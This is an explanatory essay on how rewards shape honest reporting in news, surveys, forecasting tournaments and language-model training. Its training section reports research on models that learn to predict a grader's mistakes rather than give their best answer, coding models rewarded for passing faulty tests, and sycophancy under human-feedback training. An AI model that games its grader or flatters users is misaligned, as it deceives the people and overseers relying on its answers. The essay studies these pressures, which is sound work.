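# How what a channel rewards shapes its honesty: news, surveys, forecasting tournaments and AI training

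## Reports, beliefs and rewards: the terms and a simple model

People tell others what they believe through channels such as newspapers, surveys and forecasting tournaments. These channels reward different things, and the rewards affect what people report. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the same issue because developers train them by rewarding some answers over others.

A hypothetical economist thinks there is a 30% chance that her country will be in recession a year from now, and she reports this belief three times in one week. On Monday she writes a column for a news site that pays by the number of readers. Its readers worry about their jobs and click on columns that predict trouble. On Wednesday a polling firm asks her how likely a recession is and sends her a five-euro voucher whatever she answers. On Friday she enters a probability in a forecasting tournament. In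 a year the organisers will check what happened and give her a penalty equal to the squared difference between her probability and the outcome (1 for a recession, 0 for none).

The column earns most if she puts the chance near 90%. The voucher is worth five euros whether she answers 30%, 90% or a number she picks without thinking. In the tournament, an entry of 30% brings a penalty of 0.49 if the recession comes and 0.09 if it does not, which by her own estimate averages 0.21. An entry of 90% would bring an average penalty of 0.57. Of the three, only the tournament gives her a reason to write down 30%.

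Here, a channel is any arrangement through which someone reports to others and receives a reward for the report. The news site gives an audience reward, which depends on whether the people who receive a report like, buy, share or prefer it. The poll gives a flat reward, which is the same whatever the report says. The tournament rewards scored accuracy, which its organisers measure by comparing the report with an outcome or a known answer. Its squared penalty, called the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

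A flat reward gives nobody a motive to lie, but Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that it gives nobody a motive to tell the truth either. It also doesn't reward effort, so the economist gets nothing extra for checking the latest employment figures before she answers the pollster.

### Honest, truthful, accurate, calibrated

Honesty is reporting what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. Truthfulness is reporting what is true, whether or not one believes it. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for AI systems, puts both as conditions on statements: an honest system states something only if it believes it, and a truthful system states something only if it is true. The paper adds the word "undeluded" for a system that believes only true things. A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. (So, trivially,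 is a system that never states anything, which is why nobody can aim at these properties alone.)

An honest report can be false. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a football referee who must rule on offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report offside, he passes on their call, so his ruling is honest but false. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he suspects that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct report. He is also honest and wrong, even though he had all the information he needed. A dishonest report can also be true. If the economist writes that a recession is certain while believing it unlikely, and the recession comes, her column was true but dishonest.

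A report's accuracy is how close it comes to the outcome. Some AI researchers apply the word to beliefs instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Calibration is a property of a set of reports. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts can be calibrated without being informative. If a country is in recession in 30% of years, someone who gives a 30% chance of recession every year is perfectly calibrated but gives no information specific to next year.

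A person's beliefs are a familiar idea even when nobody can check them, but working out what a language model believes is a research problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes read what a system assesses to be true from its internal workings, and that where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition. The MASK test gets around this by treating a model's consistent answers as its beliefs. Definitions of honesty also vary. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) found definitions that include truthfulness, calibration and a model's knowledge of its own limits, so two papers that both report a model's "honesty" may have measured different things.

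### A report with two rewards

A simple model, not fitted to any data, illustrates what happens when a speaker cares about both being right and pleasing her audience. She believes that an event has probability p, her audience would like to hear a, and she reports r. She loses w(r − p)² for inaccuracy and v(r − a)² for displeasing the audience, where the weights w and v set how much each loss matters to her. The first term equals the penalty she would expect from a Brier score with weight w, apart from a constant that her report cannot change.

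Her total loss is

L(r) = w(r − p)² + v(r − a)²

The slope of this curve is 2w(r − p) + 2v(r − a), and the loss is smallest where the slope is zero, which gives

r = (wp + va) / (w + v)

The economist's best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what her readers want to hear. With her p = 0.3 and their a = 0.9, giving accuracy and approval equal weight produces a report of 0.6. If accuracy weighs three times as much as approval, she reports 0.45.

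Rearranging the result gives r − p = (a − p) × v/(w + v). Her report moves a fixed share of the distance from her belief towards what her audience wants to hear, and that share is zero only when v is zero. Even if accuracy has nine times the weight of audience reward, she reports 0.36 instead of her belief of 0.3. If her readers already want to hear 0.3, she reports 0.3 however large the audience reward is, so a popular report need not be distorted.

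The report depends only on the ratio of the weights, which helps explain what happens under a flat reward. A poll adds nothing to w or v, so the respondent is left with the motives she already had. A faint wish to be right and an equally faint wish to please produce a report of 0.6, just as two equally strong wishes would. A reader who knew w, v and a could recover the belief of 0.3 from the report of 0.6, but readers seldom know these values.

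### Choice, selection and learning

The formula describes someone who knows her own belief, sees the rewards and chooses what to say. Rewards also shape reports when nobody makes that calculation.

One way is selection, in which the channel determines who gets to speak. Suppose ten columnists honestly estimate the chance of a recession, with answers from 5% to 95%, and the editor renews the contracts of the three with the most readers. If those three are the gloomiest, the site turns gloomier although no columnist has changed a word. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates this mechanism in research, with no scientist ever cheating. In the simulation, laboratories test hypotheses and publish the results. Careful work lowers the rate of false positives but takes longer, and laboratories that publish more are more likely to pass their methods on to new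 ones. Over many generations, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to giraffes, whose necks grew longer because long-necked animals left more offspring, without any animal stretching its neck.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. Because of the error, how often a laboratory repeated earlier studies had no effect on its success. With the error fixed, low-effort replications were rewarded most at first, so effort fell and replications rose until laboratories did almost nothing else. Once effort had fallen far enough, low-effort new studies were rewarded more and displaced the replications. Effort still ended up as low as in the original, so the logic holds, but it is harder to say whether it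 explains actual science. Smaldino and McElreath also gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that is there, and found an average of 0.24 for small effects, with no sign of an increase over six decades. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would researchers who knowingly choose quick studies.

Learning is different again, because the same person stays in place and her habits change. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day, after adjustment for factors such as how much they tweeted and how many followers they had. Users with long histories on the platform reacted less to recent feedback, as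 expected if they had already learned what their followers reward. The effect is small, the data are observational, and outrage is not the same as falsehood, but people can make this kind of day-by-day adjustment without planning to.

Evidence is mixed on whether feedback changes people's beliefs or only what they report. In *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022) asked people whether killing and eating animals is part of human nature, showed them two comments supposedly from other participants, and measured their opinions again in an anonymous survey up to two weeks later. Private opinions shifted, but the largest shift followed one supportive and one hostile comment, which the researchers had expected to cancel out. The simple idea that approval strengthens an opinion does not predict this result.

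Better evidence comes from debating competitions, where chance decides which side a speaker must argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. Before the debaters knew their sides, those later assigned to each side held the same beliefs about relevant facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. The survey paid for accurate answers under a scoring rule that favours honest ones, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no detectable difference to these beliefs. The paper attributes part of the effect to debaters collecting arguments for one side and then failing to allow for having done so.

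In the model, p itself had moved towards a. A debater who then reports her belief is honest, but her report is on average further from the truth than it would have been before she had a side to argue. A reward can therefore produce false reports without anyone lying, and a scoring rule that only ensures honesty will not prevent them.

### How developers train a language model

Training is closest to learning. It comes in stages, and what assigns the reward differs from one to the next.

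In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. The network scores well when it gives a high probability to the one that actually comes next. Nobody marks the statements in the collection as true or false. The resulting network, called a base model, can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually then train it to imitate sample answers so that it responds to instructions.

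In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Because people are slow and expensive, developers typically train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use it to score answers. They then train the original model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, treats training on instructions, then building a reward model, then reinforcement learning as the standard recipe.

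In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, so the score does not depend on human taste. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, gives three examples of such checks: whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer, whether code passes its tests, and whether the model found a particular fact.

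The grader is whatever assigns the reward: a person, a reward model, another language model or a program. At first sight, RLHF gives an audience reward, which may encourage sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy), while RLVR rewards scored accuracy. Pretraining has no obvious counterpart among the human channels.

There is an important difference between all of this and the economist's week. The tournament pays her for the forecast she is making now, and it works on her existing wish to score well. Friedl and colleagues, whose paper concerns getting AI systems to report what they know, stress that training has to do something harder: it must shape what the system aims at, so that it answers honestly later, when a user simply asks and no reward follows. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes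 the process as reinforcement learning strengthening whatever patterns inside the network led to rewarded behaviour. The essay calls this selection, and among patterns it is. Seen from outside, one system is acquiring habits. (Developers also drop some trained models and release others, which is selection in the editor's sense.)

The habit a model forms depends on the grader's mistakes. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model earns reward for matching the labels. If the engineer's errors are random, the model's best guess about the code may still be the answer that earns the most reward. But if the engineer regularly misses one kind of bug, and the model can learn to anticipate that, it earns more by predicting the engineer's labels. Friedl and colleagues prove, for a broad class of simplified settings, that when the grader makes learnable mistakes like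 this, every system that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. In those cases, it gives the grader's answer instead of its own best guess. The theorem covers only systems that reach the maximum, and real training stops well short of it.

None of that requires an intention to deceive. *Truthful AI* defines an AI "lie" without referring to intention, as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little pressure towards truth. The paper also describes a machine counterpart of the debaters. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for saying something false, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

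### Mixed rewards

The three rewards are simplifications, and hardly any real institution offers only one. A columnist may lose her reputation if her predictions keep failing, and a forecaster in a tournament may have followers to impress. An adviser to a minister usually has political views and cares what the minister does with the advice. Lehmann leaves this motive out of his analysis because it changes the problem so much. Channels can also change their mix of rewards. In six experiments with 951 people, *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (2023) found that participants shared more true information relative to false when social rewards and punishments depended on whether the information was true.

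A result that holds for one reward alone can fail when another is added. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still favours honesty when a forecast is unlikely to be checked, because the small chance of scoring shrinks every expected penalty by the same factor and so doesn't change the best answer. One could, for example, ask experts about ten studies and score them only on the one that somebody later repeats. But if the economist's readers reward her too, a smaller chance of scoring does change her best answer. With equal weights on accuracy and the readers' reward, she reported 0.6. If the organisers score only one forecast in ten, the accuracy weight falls to a tenth of its value while the readers' weight stays the same, and her best report becomes 0.85.

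Training runs also mix rewards. In an example from the essay on behavioural selection, a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, a model that writes only correct code gets less reward than one that also passes the faulty tests and scores well with the reward model.

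## News and social media: reporting paid for by an audience

News outlets earn money when people buy, click or subscribe, and when advertisers pay to reach those people. Ellman and Germano, who study news funded by advertising, quote the president of the French channel TF1 as saying that he sold Coca-Cola "human brain time". In 4gravitons' September 2026 blog post *Paying the Truthseekers*, a physicist turned journalist writes that facts are now free from so many sources that outlets have to compete on how they select and present them, and most of all on entertainment. Outlets can still earn money from accuracy, but only from readers who want it and can recognise it.

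An outlet can usually please its readers without printing anything false. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) give the example of official figures that show US unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports that 200,000 more people are out of work, quotes an economist who blames the government and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points and quotes a strategist who thinks this is a good time to buy shares. Neither story contains a false statement, but the first omits the starting rate and the second omits the level, so readers come away with opposite impressions. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this slanting. It is hard to classify if honesty means reporting what one believes, because a reporter can believe each of her sentences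 and still convey something she doesn't believe.

### Readers who enjoy agreement

Why would a newspaper slant? In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, the reason is that readers like news that fits what they already think. A newspaper receives some data d, for example on economic growth, and prints n = d + s, where s is the slant it adds. A reader who believes b gets a benefit of

U = u − ws² − v(n − b)² − P

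Here u is the basic value of reading a newspaper, P is its price, w is how much the reader dislikes slant, which takes effort to see through, and v is how much she dislikes news that contradicts her. If v is zero, newspapers report the data without slant, and a competitor only lowers the price.

If v is positive and all readers share the same belief, a newspaper can charge the most when it prints

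n = (wd + vb) / (w + v)

The same weighted average described the economist's column on the recession, where the weights reflected how much she cared about being right and about pleasing people. Here both weights come from the readers, so the publisher needs no opinion about the economy. If the data show growth of 2%, readers believe it is zero, and the weights are equal, the coverage will read as if growth were 1%.

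A second newspaper doesn't make reporting more accurate, because it faces the same readers and so slants in the same way and competes on price. If readers disagree with each other, competition makes each paper more slanted, because it moves towards one end of the spectrum, where it has a loyal audience and less reason to cut its price. Someone who reads both papers can use one slant to correct for the other and get close to the data. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does, although the benefit goes to the few people who read both.

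### Readers who only want the truth

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) assumes that readers want only the truth, not agreement with their own views, but cannot tell in advance which outlets are good. Outlets in this model still profit from slanting their reports.

Suppose a disputed question has two possible answers, L and R, and readers give L a 60% chance of being right. Half the outlets are good, which means they know the answer and print it. The other half are weak and rely on a signal, such as a single source, that is right 70% of the time. Readers can't tell which kind of outlet they are reading, and they assume that a weak outlet prints whatever its signal shows.

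A good outlet reports L 60% of the time. A weak outlet that prints its signal reports L 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 when L is right, plus 0.4 × 0.3 when it isn't). A reader who sees a report of L puts the chance that the outlet is good at 0.60/(0.60 + 0.54), or 53%. After a report of R, the figure is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.46), or 47%. Good outlets are right more often and L is more likely to be right, so under the reader's assumption a report of L is slight evidence of quality.

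Suppose a weak outlet's source points to R. Given the source and the 60% starting chance of L, the outlet should think R has a 61% chance of being right. But printing R would leave its reputation at 47%, and printing L would leave it at 53%. If its income rises with its reputation, it prints L even though it thinks L is probably wrong.

The calculation changes if readers learn the truth before they judge the outlet. After a correct report, they are 59% sure that the outlet is good (1/(1 + 0.7)), and after a wrong one they are certain that it is weak, because good outlets make no errors. The outlet's expected reputation, measured as readers' confidence that it is good, is 0.61 × 0.59 = 0.36 if it prints R and 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.23 if it prints L.

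| Expected reputation of a weak outlet whose source points to R | Prints L | Prints R |
|---|---|---|
| Readers never learn the answer | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Readers always learn the answer | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Most news falls between these rows. By printing L, the outlet gains about 0.06 when the answer stays hidden and loses about 0.13 when it comes out. With these numbers, the outlet does better by being honest if readers learn the answer more than about 32% of the time. Election results easily pass that threshold, but the effect of a minimum wage law on employment may never reach it.

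Readers who suspect pandering can reduce it but not eliminate it. If they expected every weak outlet to print L whatever its source said, a report of R would be proof of quality, so weak outlets would want to print R too. In equilibrium, a weak outlet whose source points to R prints L about 13% of the time. At that rate, either report leaves the outlet's reputation at 50%, so readers learn nothing about its quality from which one it prints.

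The 2006 paper predicts less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth. It predicts that competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce bias, because a rival may expose an error. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, by contrast, a rival either leaves the slant unchanged or makes it worse.

### What newspapers print and what readers choose

Both models predict that newspapers lean towards their readers' views, and American newspapers do. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured slant by finding phrases that one party in Congress used far more than the other. In 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted such phrases in the news pages of 433 daily newspapers, leaving out opinion pieces where they could,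 and compared the results with local voting and with circulation by postal area.

Newspapers in more Republican markets used more Republican language. Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in measured slant, and the owner's identity explained about 4%, a share too small to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that a newspaper that moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant would lose about 18% of its variable profit, although the margin of error is wide. Newspapers might have shaped their readers' politics instead of following them, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the analysis using only the part of local politics predicted by church attendance, which newspapers are unlikely to affect. The result was similar.

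Readers account for 20% of the variation in Gentzkow and Shapiro's index, but Gentzkow and Shapiro also estimate that 63% of the variation is measurement error. If that error is unrelated to readers' politics, readers account for roughly half of the real variation. Even after correcting for measurement error, the index would miss any mistake that all the newspapers made, because it compares them with each other and not with the truth.

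These data also cannot show which model is right. A conservative who avoids a liberal newspaper may dislike reading it or may think it inaccurate. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, designed experiments to separate the two motives. They told American voters that an official report estimated a proposed $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and cut employment by 1.4 million jobs. *The Boston Herald* had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. They told half the participants about the first article and half about the second, then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter of the paper's top stories on economic policy. A second experiment did the same with a Republican healthcare plan, using an article that had given only the figure that hurt the Republicans and another that had given both.

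| Group | Slant of the article | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | Right | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden voters | Left | −0.72 | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Trump voters | Right | −0.17 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Trump voters | Left | −0.54 | −5.2 |

Between 16% and 19% of people signed up after hearing about the balanced article, so a fall of 8.6 percentage points is nearly half of the demand. Biden voters provide the cleanest test of whether readers care only about accuracy. They rated the newspaper as less accurate by similar amounts whichever way it leaned, but their sign-ups fell sharply only when it leaned against them, which would not happen if accuracy were all they cared about.

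The Trump voters' responses are harder to interpret. They barely lowered their rating of the paper when it leaned their way. The reputation model predicts this, because people take a report that fits their beliefs as a sign of a good outlet. Their smaller loss of interest could therefore come from either motive. The 5.2-point fall is also significant at the usual 5% level only after adjustment for background characteristics.

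From all four comparisons, Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy has 41% of the weight in readers' choices and agreement 59%, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the two could be equal. Slant did not significantly increase sign-ups in any group. On these figures, a newspaper that printed both numbers would attract about as many readers from the side it might have flattered, and more from the other side, than one that left one out. But the participants had just seen exactly what the newspaper omitted. Ordinary readers seldom have the underlying report, and a newspaper won't lose readers over slant they can't detect.

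### Clicks, likes and trust

An online outlet can measure within hours how many clicks each headline gets. Upworthy, among the most successful pioneers of clickbait, commonly asked its editors for 25 headlines per story, then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and compared the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million displays. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%.

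Those percentages are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 displays. Click rates within a single test could differ far more. For one story, a headline about a rape at work drew clicks from 0.92% of visitors, and one that asked them to support the troops drew 0.21%. Robertson and colleagues also found that a headline's length influenced clicks more than its negativity did. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive than negative words, so its editors had not simply followed the incentive to be negative.

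The Upworthy Archive (2024), which publishes the data, announced in June 2024 that random assignment had probably failed in 22% of the tests. Seven research teams that had published causal findings from the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of the findings changed materially.

This kind of testing selects headlines the way the editor renews the most-read columnists, so headlines can become gloomier even if no one at the site wants gloomier news. But the experiments measured attention, and a gloomy headline may be accurate. They show that the channel rewards gloomy headlines, whether the writer is dishonest or honestly reporting grim news.

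On social media, users reward each other. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, a 2026 literature review, describes a recurring argument in this research that platforms may oppose misinformation, but they profit from the engagement that a successful false story brings. Whether individual users have the same incentive depends on what the platform's buttons let them reward, and researchers can test this by changing the buttons.

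In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual "like" and "dislike". They first had 106 people react to 100 news posts, half of them true. To measure how well each button tracked the truth, they subtracted the share of false posts that got a positive reaction from the share of true posts that did, and did the reverse for negative reactions. The trust and distrust buttons averaged 13 points and the like and dislike buttons 5, which suggests that people like some posts they don't believe.

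New participants then chose which posts to share on a simulated platform and saw how others had reacted. The researchers replayed reactions from the first experiment, but participants thought they were live. In one version, with 288 people, those who saw trust or distrust counts shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was 8.5 points for those who saw likes or dislikes and 8.4 for those who saw no reactions. In another version, with 391 people, positive and negative counts appeared together, and the gaps were 10 points with trust and distrust, 4 with likes and dislikes, and 1 with no reactions.

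People who received likes were about as careful about the truth as people who received no feedback. Trust feedback didn't make people share less. In the second version, people who received it shared 36% of posts, compared with 30% for those who received likes and 26% for those who received no feedback. In three of the four sharing experiments, people who had received trust feedback were also better afterwards at judging which posts were true.

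Trust still comes from the audience, however, and depends on what the audience already believes. In the second version, the researchers used only posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted at similar rates. If the reputation model is right, users on a platform where most people share a mistaken belief would trust posts that repeat it. The *Boston Herald* experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since Trump voters rated the paper almost as accurate when it left out the fact that favoured the other side as when it included it.

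Clicks may also be a poor measure of what the audience wants. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, gave social media users an interface for choosing their news sources again. Those who used it ended up with sources that were less slanted, more reliable and closer to their stated preferences, and the changes lasted more than a month. Part of the slant in people's feeds therefore remained simply because they had not changed their sources, and an outlet that treats every click as a considered preference will overestimate the demand for slant. Developers who train language models on users' reactions run the same risk.

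### Famous experts and known audiences

News outlets also reward individual experts by quoting them and inviting them back. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions over about two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The experts whom the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Experts who explained events through one big idea predicted less accurately than those who drew on many, but they made better guests because they offered a clear story with few qualifications.

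The finding is a correlation. Producers may pick people who are already overconfident, or experts may learn once they are famous that confidence gets them invited back. Tetlock's data don't cleanly separate these explanations. Either way, viewers who take fame as a sign of accuracy will be misled.

Answering to an audience does not always make people less accurate. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock gathered experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone else. Participants who knew that person's views before forming their own tended to shift towards them. Those who didn't know the views more often considered several sides and looked for weaknesses in their own reasoning before someone else could. Participants who had already committed to a position when they learned they would have to justify it tended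 to defend it.

The simple model from the economist's column helps explain the contrast. The economist can move her report towards what her audience wants to hear only if she has some idea what that is. If she has none, her best protection against criticism is a position she can defend to anyone.

Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improved judgment most reliably when people did not know their audience's views, and when the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy and asked how they had reached their conclusions, not just what they concluded. Even then, it mainly reduced errors caused by too little thought. It made some biases worse, because people trying hard to justify themselves gave weight to irrelevant details. A columnist with a partisan readership usually works under less favorable conditions. She knows her readers' views and, if she works online, can check which of her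 opinions they rewarded.

### What holds slant back

Some readers will pay for accuracy because they act on what they read. A trader who buys on the strength of a false report loses money and soon learns which service caused the loss. Both models predict little slant in the news traders buy, because traders care little whether it agrees with their views and they quickly find out the truth. 4gravitons mentions Bloomberg terminals, the expensive data services used in finance, as perhaps the last place where people pay to hear important news first. Accurate political news seldom benefits its readers so directly. A voter who is wrong about the minimum wage may never notice, and her vote is very unlikely to have changed the law.

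Professional norms influence reporters directly. Under codes of ethics such as that of the Society of Professional Journalists in the United States, reporters should check information before publishing it, give people a chance to answer criticism and correct mistakes promptly. Reporters who care about their colleagues' respect have a second audience, whose tastes differ from those of the paying audience. Reporters also face pressure from outsiders to break these norms, lately including people who have bet on what a story will report.

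A reporting norm is strongest when the whole profession shares it, and it weakens when outlets can recruit from outside. Owners can have a financial reason to replace their reporters. Gentzkow and Shapiro consider a newspaper whose local reporters have different politics from its readers. Writing for the reporters' tastes instead of the readers' would cost it about 18% of variable profit, while the salaries of reporters and editors come to roughly 10%. The newspaper would therefore save money by hiring people willing to write what readers want, unless the replacements cost 180% more. This is an economic argument that norms can't last long, but it concerns political taste, which varies from one reporter to the next. If nearly all qualified reporters refuse to omit an inconvenient figure, an owner can't easily find replacements who will.

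Corrections matter because they let readers learn the truth. In the worked example, weak outlets had reason to be honest once readers learned the truth about a third of the time. Corrections can have this effect only if they reach the people who saw the original report. But a correction draws attention to the outlet's own error, so an outlet that cared only about its reputation next week would often prefer to stay silent. This is why the profession treats correction as a duty.

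Libel law adds a financial penalty for false reporting, which can counter a strong reward from the audience. After the 2020 presidential election, Fox News broadcast false claims that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had helped to rig the vote. Dominion sued, and the case revealed internal messages in which hosts and executives dismissed the claims and worried about losing viewers to more sympathetic channels. In April 2023 Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million to settle. Such cases are hard to win in the United States because a public figure has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The law therefore punishes dishonesty more than error. It also requires a victim with a reputation to defend, so nobody can sue for libel over a misleading headline about the unemployment rate.

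In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, w can represent all these pressures. They note that their results don't depend on readers disliking slant, because a penalty for the newspaper, such as damage to its reputation, would have the same effect. A larger w reduces slant but does not remove it.

The resulting harm may be smaller than public debate suggests. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, used surveys and records of online behaviour from around the 2020 and 2022 US elections and found that few people had one-sided news diets online. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, cite several studies in which people could recognise fake news, and others in which it circulated less than early reports had indicated. *The cultural ecology of social media* (2026) adds that flagged misinformation is a tiny part of what people see online,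 and that seeing it does not necessarily change anyone's mind.

These findings address concerns about fabricated stories better than concerns about slant, because fact-checkers flag false statements. The two unemployment stories contain none, so a count of flagged posts would be zero for both newspapers.

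## Surveys: answers paid the same whatever they say

In 1988, near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national election survey asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did, as Prior, Sood and Khanna recount in *You Cannot be Serious* (2015). In 2000, at the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, Republicans gave more negative answers about the economy than Democrats.

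Nobody paid either side to flatter its party, and survey respondents have no buyers to please, so their answers depend on the motives they bring with them. They may enjoy speaking up for their party, or they may pick an answer without much thought. They may also want to look good to the interviewer or to themselves, which survey researchers call social desirability. In one of Prior and colleagues' experiments, people typically spent 9 seconds on a survey screen when correct answers earned nothing and 30 seconds when each earned $2.

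The way pollsters write questions can make this worse. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" option and about half of the questions had only two possible answers. Someone who doesn't know the answer still has to choose one, and party loyalty is an easy way to decide.

### Misreporting or biased inference

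Expressive responding means giving survey answers that favour one's party more than one's underlying perceptions do. Researchers have two main explanations for it: deliberate misreporting, also called partisan cheerleading, and congenial inference. Suppose a pollster asks a Democrat for the unemployment rate while a Republican is president. If she misreports deliberately, she remembers that the rate is about 5% but says 8% to make the president look bad. If she makes a congenial inference, she doesn't remember the figure, reasons that Republicans run the economy badly, and reports 8% as her estimate. With more effort, she might have recalled that several shops in her town were hiring and come up with a lower number.

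If she misreports, she is dishonest, because she says 8% but believes 5%. If she makes a biased inference, she is honest in the sense used so far, because she reports what she believes at that moment, although her belief is a poor summary of what she knows. The debaters who came to believe the side they had to argue were in a similar position. Many survey researchers think that most answers come from this kind of inference, because people seldom have a ready-made belief about the unemployment rate and form one from whatever comes to mind.

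She may also know that she has no idea, and guess 8% because that number suits her party. She doesn't believe 8% is wrong, but she presents a guess as if it were knowledge.

The explanations also have different implications for voting. Prior and colleagues call their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy", because someone who hides an inconvenient fact from a pollster can still use it in the voting booth. The news is less good for democracy if the respondent made a biased inference, since she may well make the same one when she judges the president.

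### What payment can change

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, model a respondent who chooses between two answers, one of which flatters her party. She believes that the flattering answer has probability p of being correct. She gets a pleasure c from giving it, and a payment I if her answer turns out to be correct. She also values honesty, which the model counts as the probability that her answer is true. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the other answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the flattering one if

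c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

If she thinks the flattering answer has a 30% chance of being right, then without payment she gives it whenever c is above 0.4. A payment of 1 raises that threshold to 0.8, so a respondent with c = 0.6 switches to the answer she believes. But if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, the threshold is zero at any payment, because neither answer improves her chance of earning the money and she might as well support her party.

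Payment for "don't know" is meant for this second respondent. In one of Bullock and colleagues' examples, a correct answer pays 1, and "don't know" is worth 1.25, counting both the payment and the satisfaction of admitting ignorance. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the answer that flatters her party is worth 1.1, so she says "don't know". With c = 0.3, the flattering answer is worth 1.3, so she still gives it.

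Bullock and colleagues tested the model twice. In 2008 they asked 419 Democrats and Republicans factual questions with partisan implications, such as how casualties in Iraq had changed, and gave them 20 seconds for each. For every correct answer, some participants got an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers valued each entry at about 17 cents. Payment reduced the average gap between the parties by 55%, from 11.8% to 5.3% of a scale running from the most Republican answer to the most Democratic one.

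In a 2012 experiment, 795 partisans recruited online answered questions by moving a slider. The average gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 14.5% of the scale when participants received a flat bonus and 5.8% when correct answers earned between 10 cents and a dollar, a reduction of 60%. A separate group could also earn money by choosing "don't know", though only a fifth to a third as much as for a correct answer. In that group 48% of answers were "don't know", and the gap was 2.8%, or 80% smaller than with the flat bonus. On a question about the change in unemployment under George W. Bush, gaps of these sizes would be about 0.9 percentage points with the flat bonus, 0.4 with payment for correct answers and 0.2 with payment for both correct answers and "don't know".

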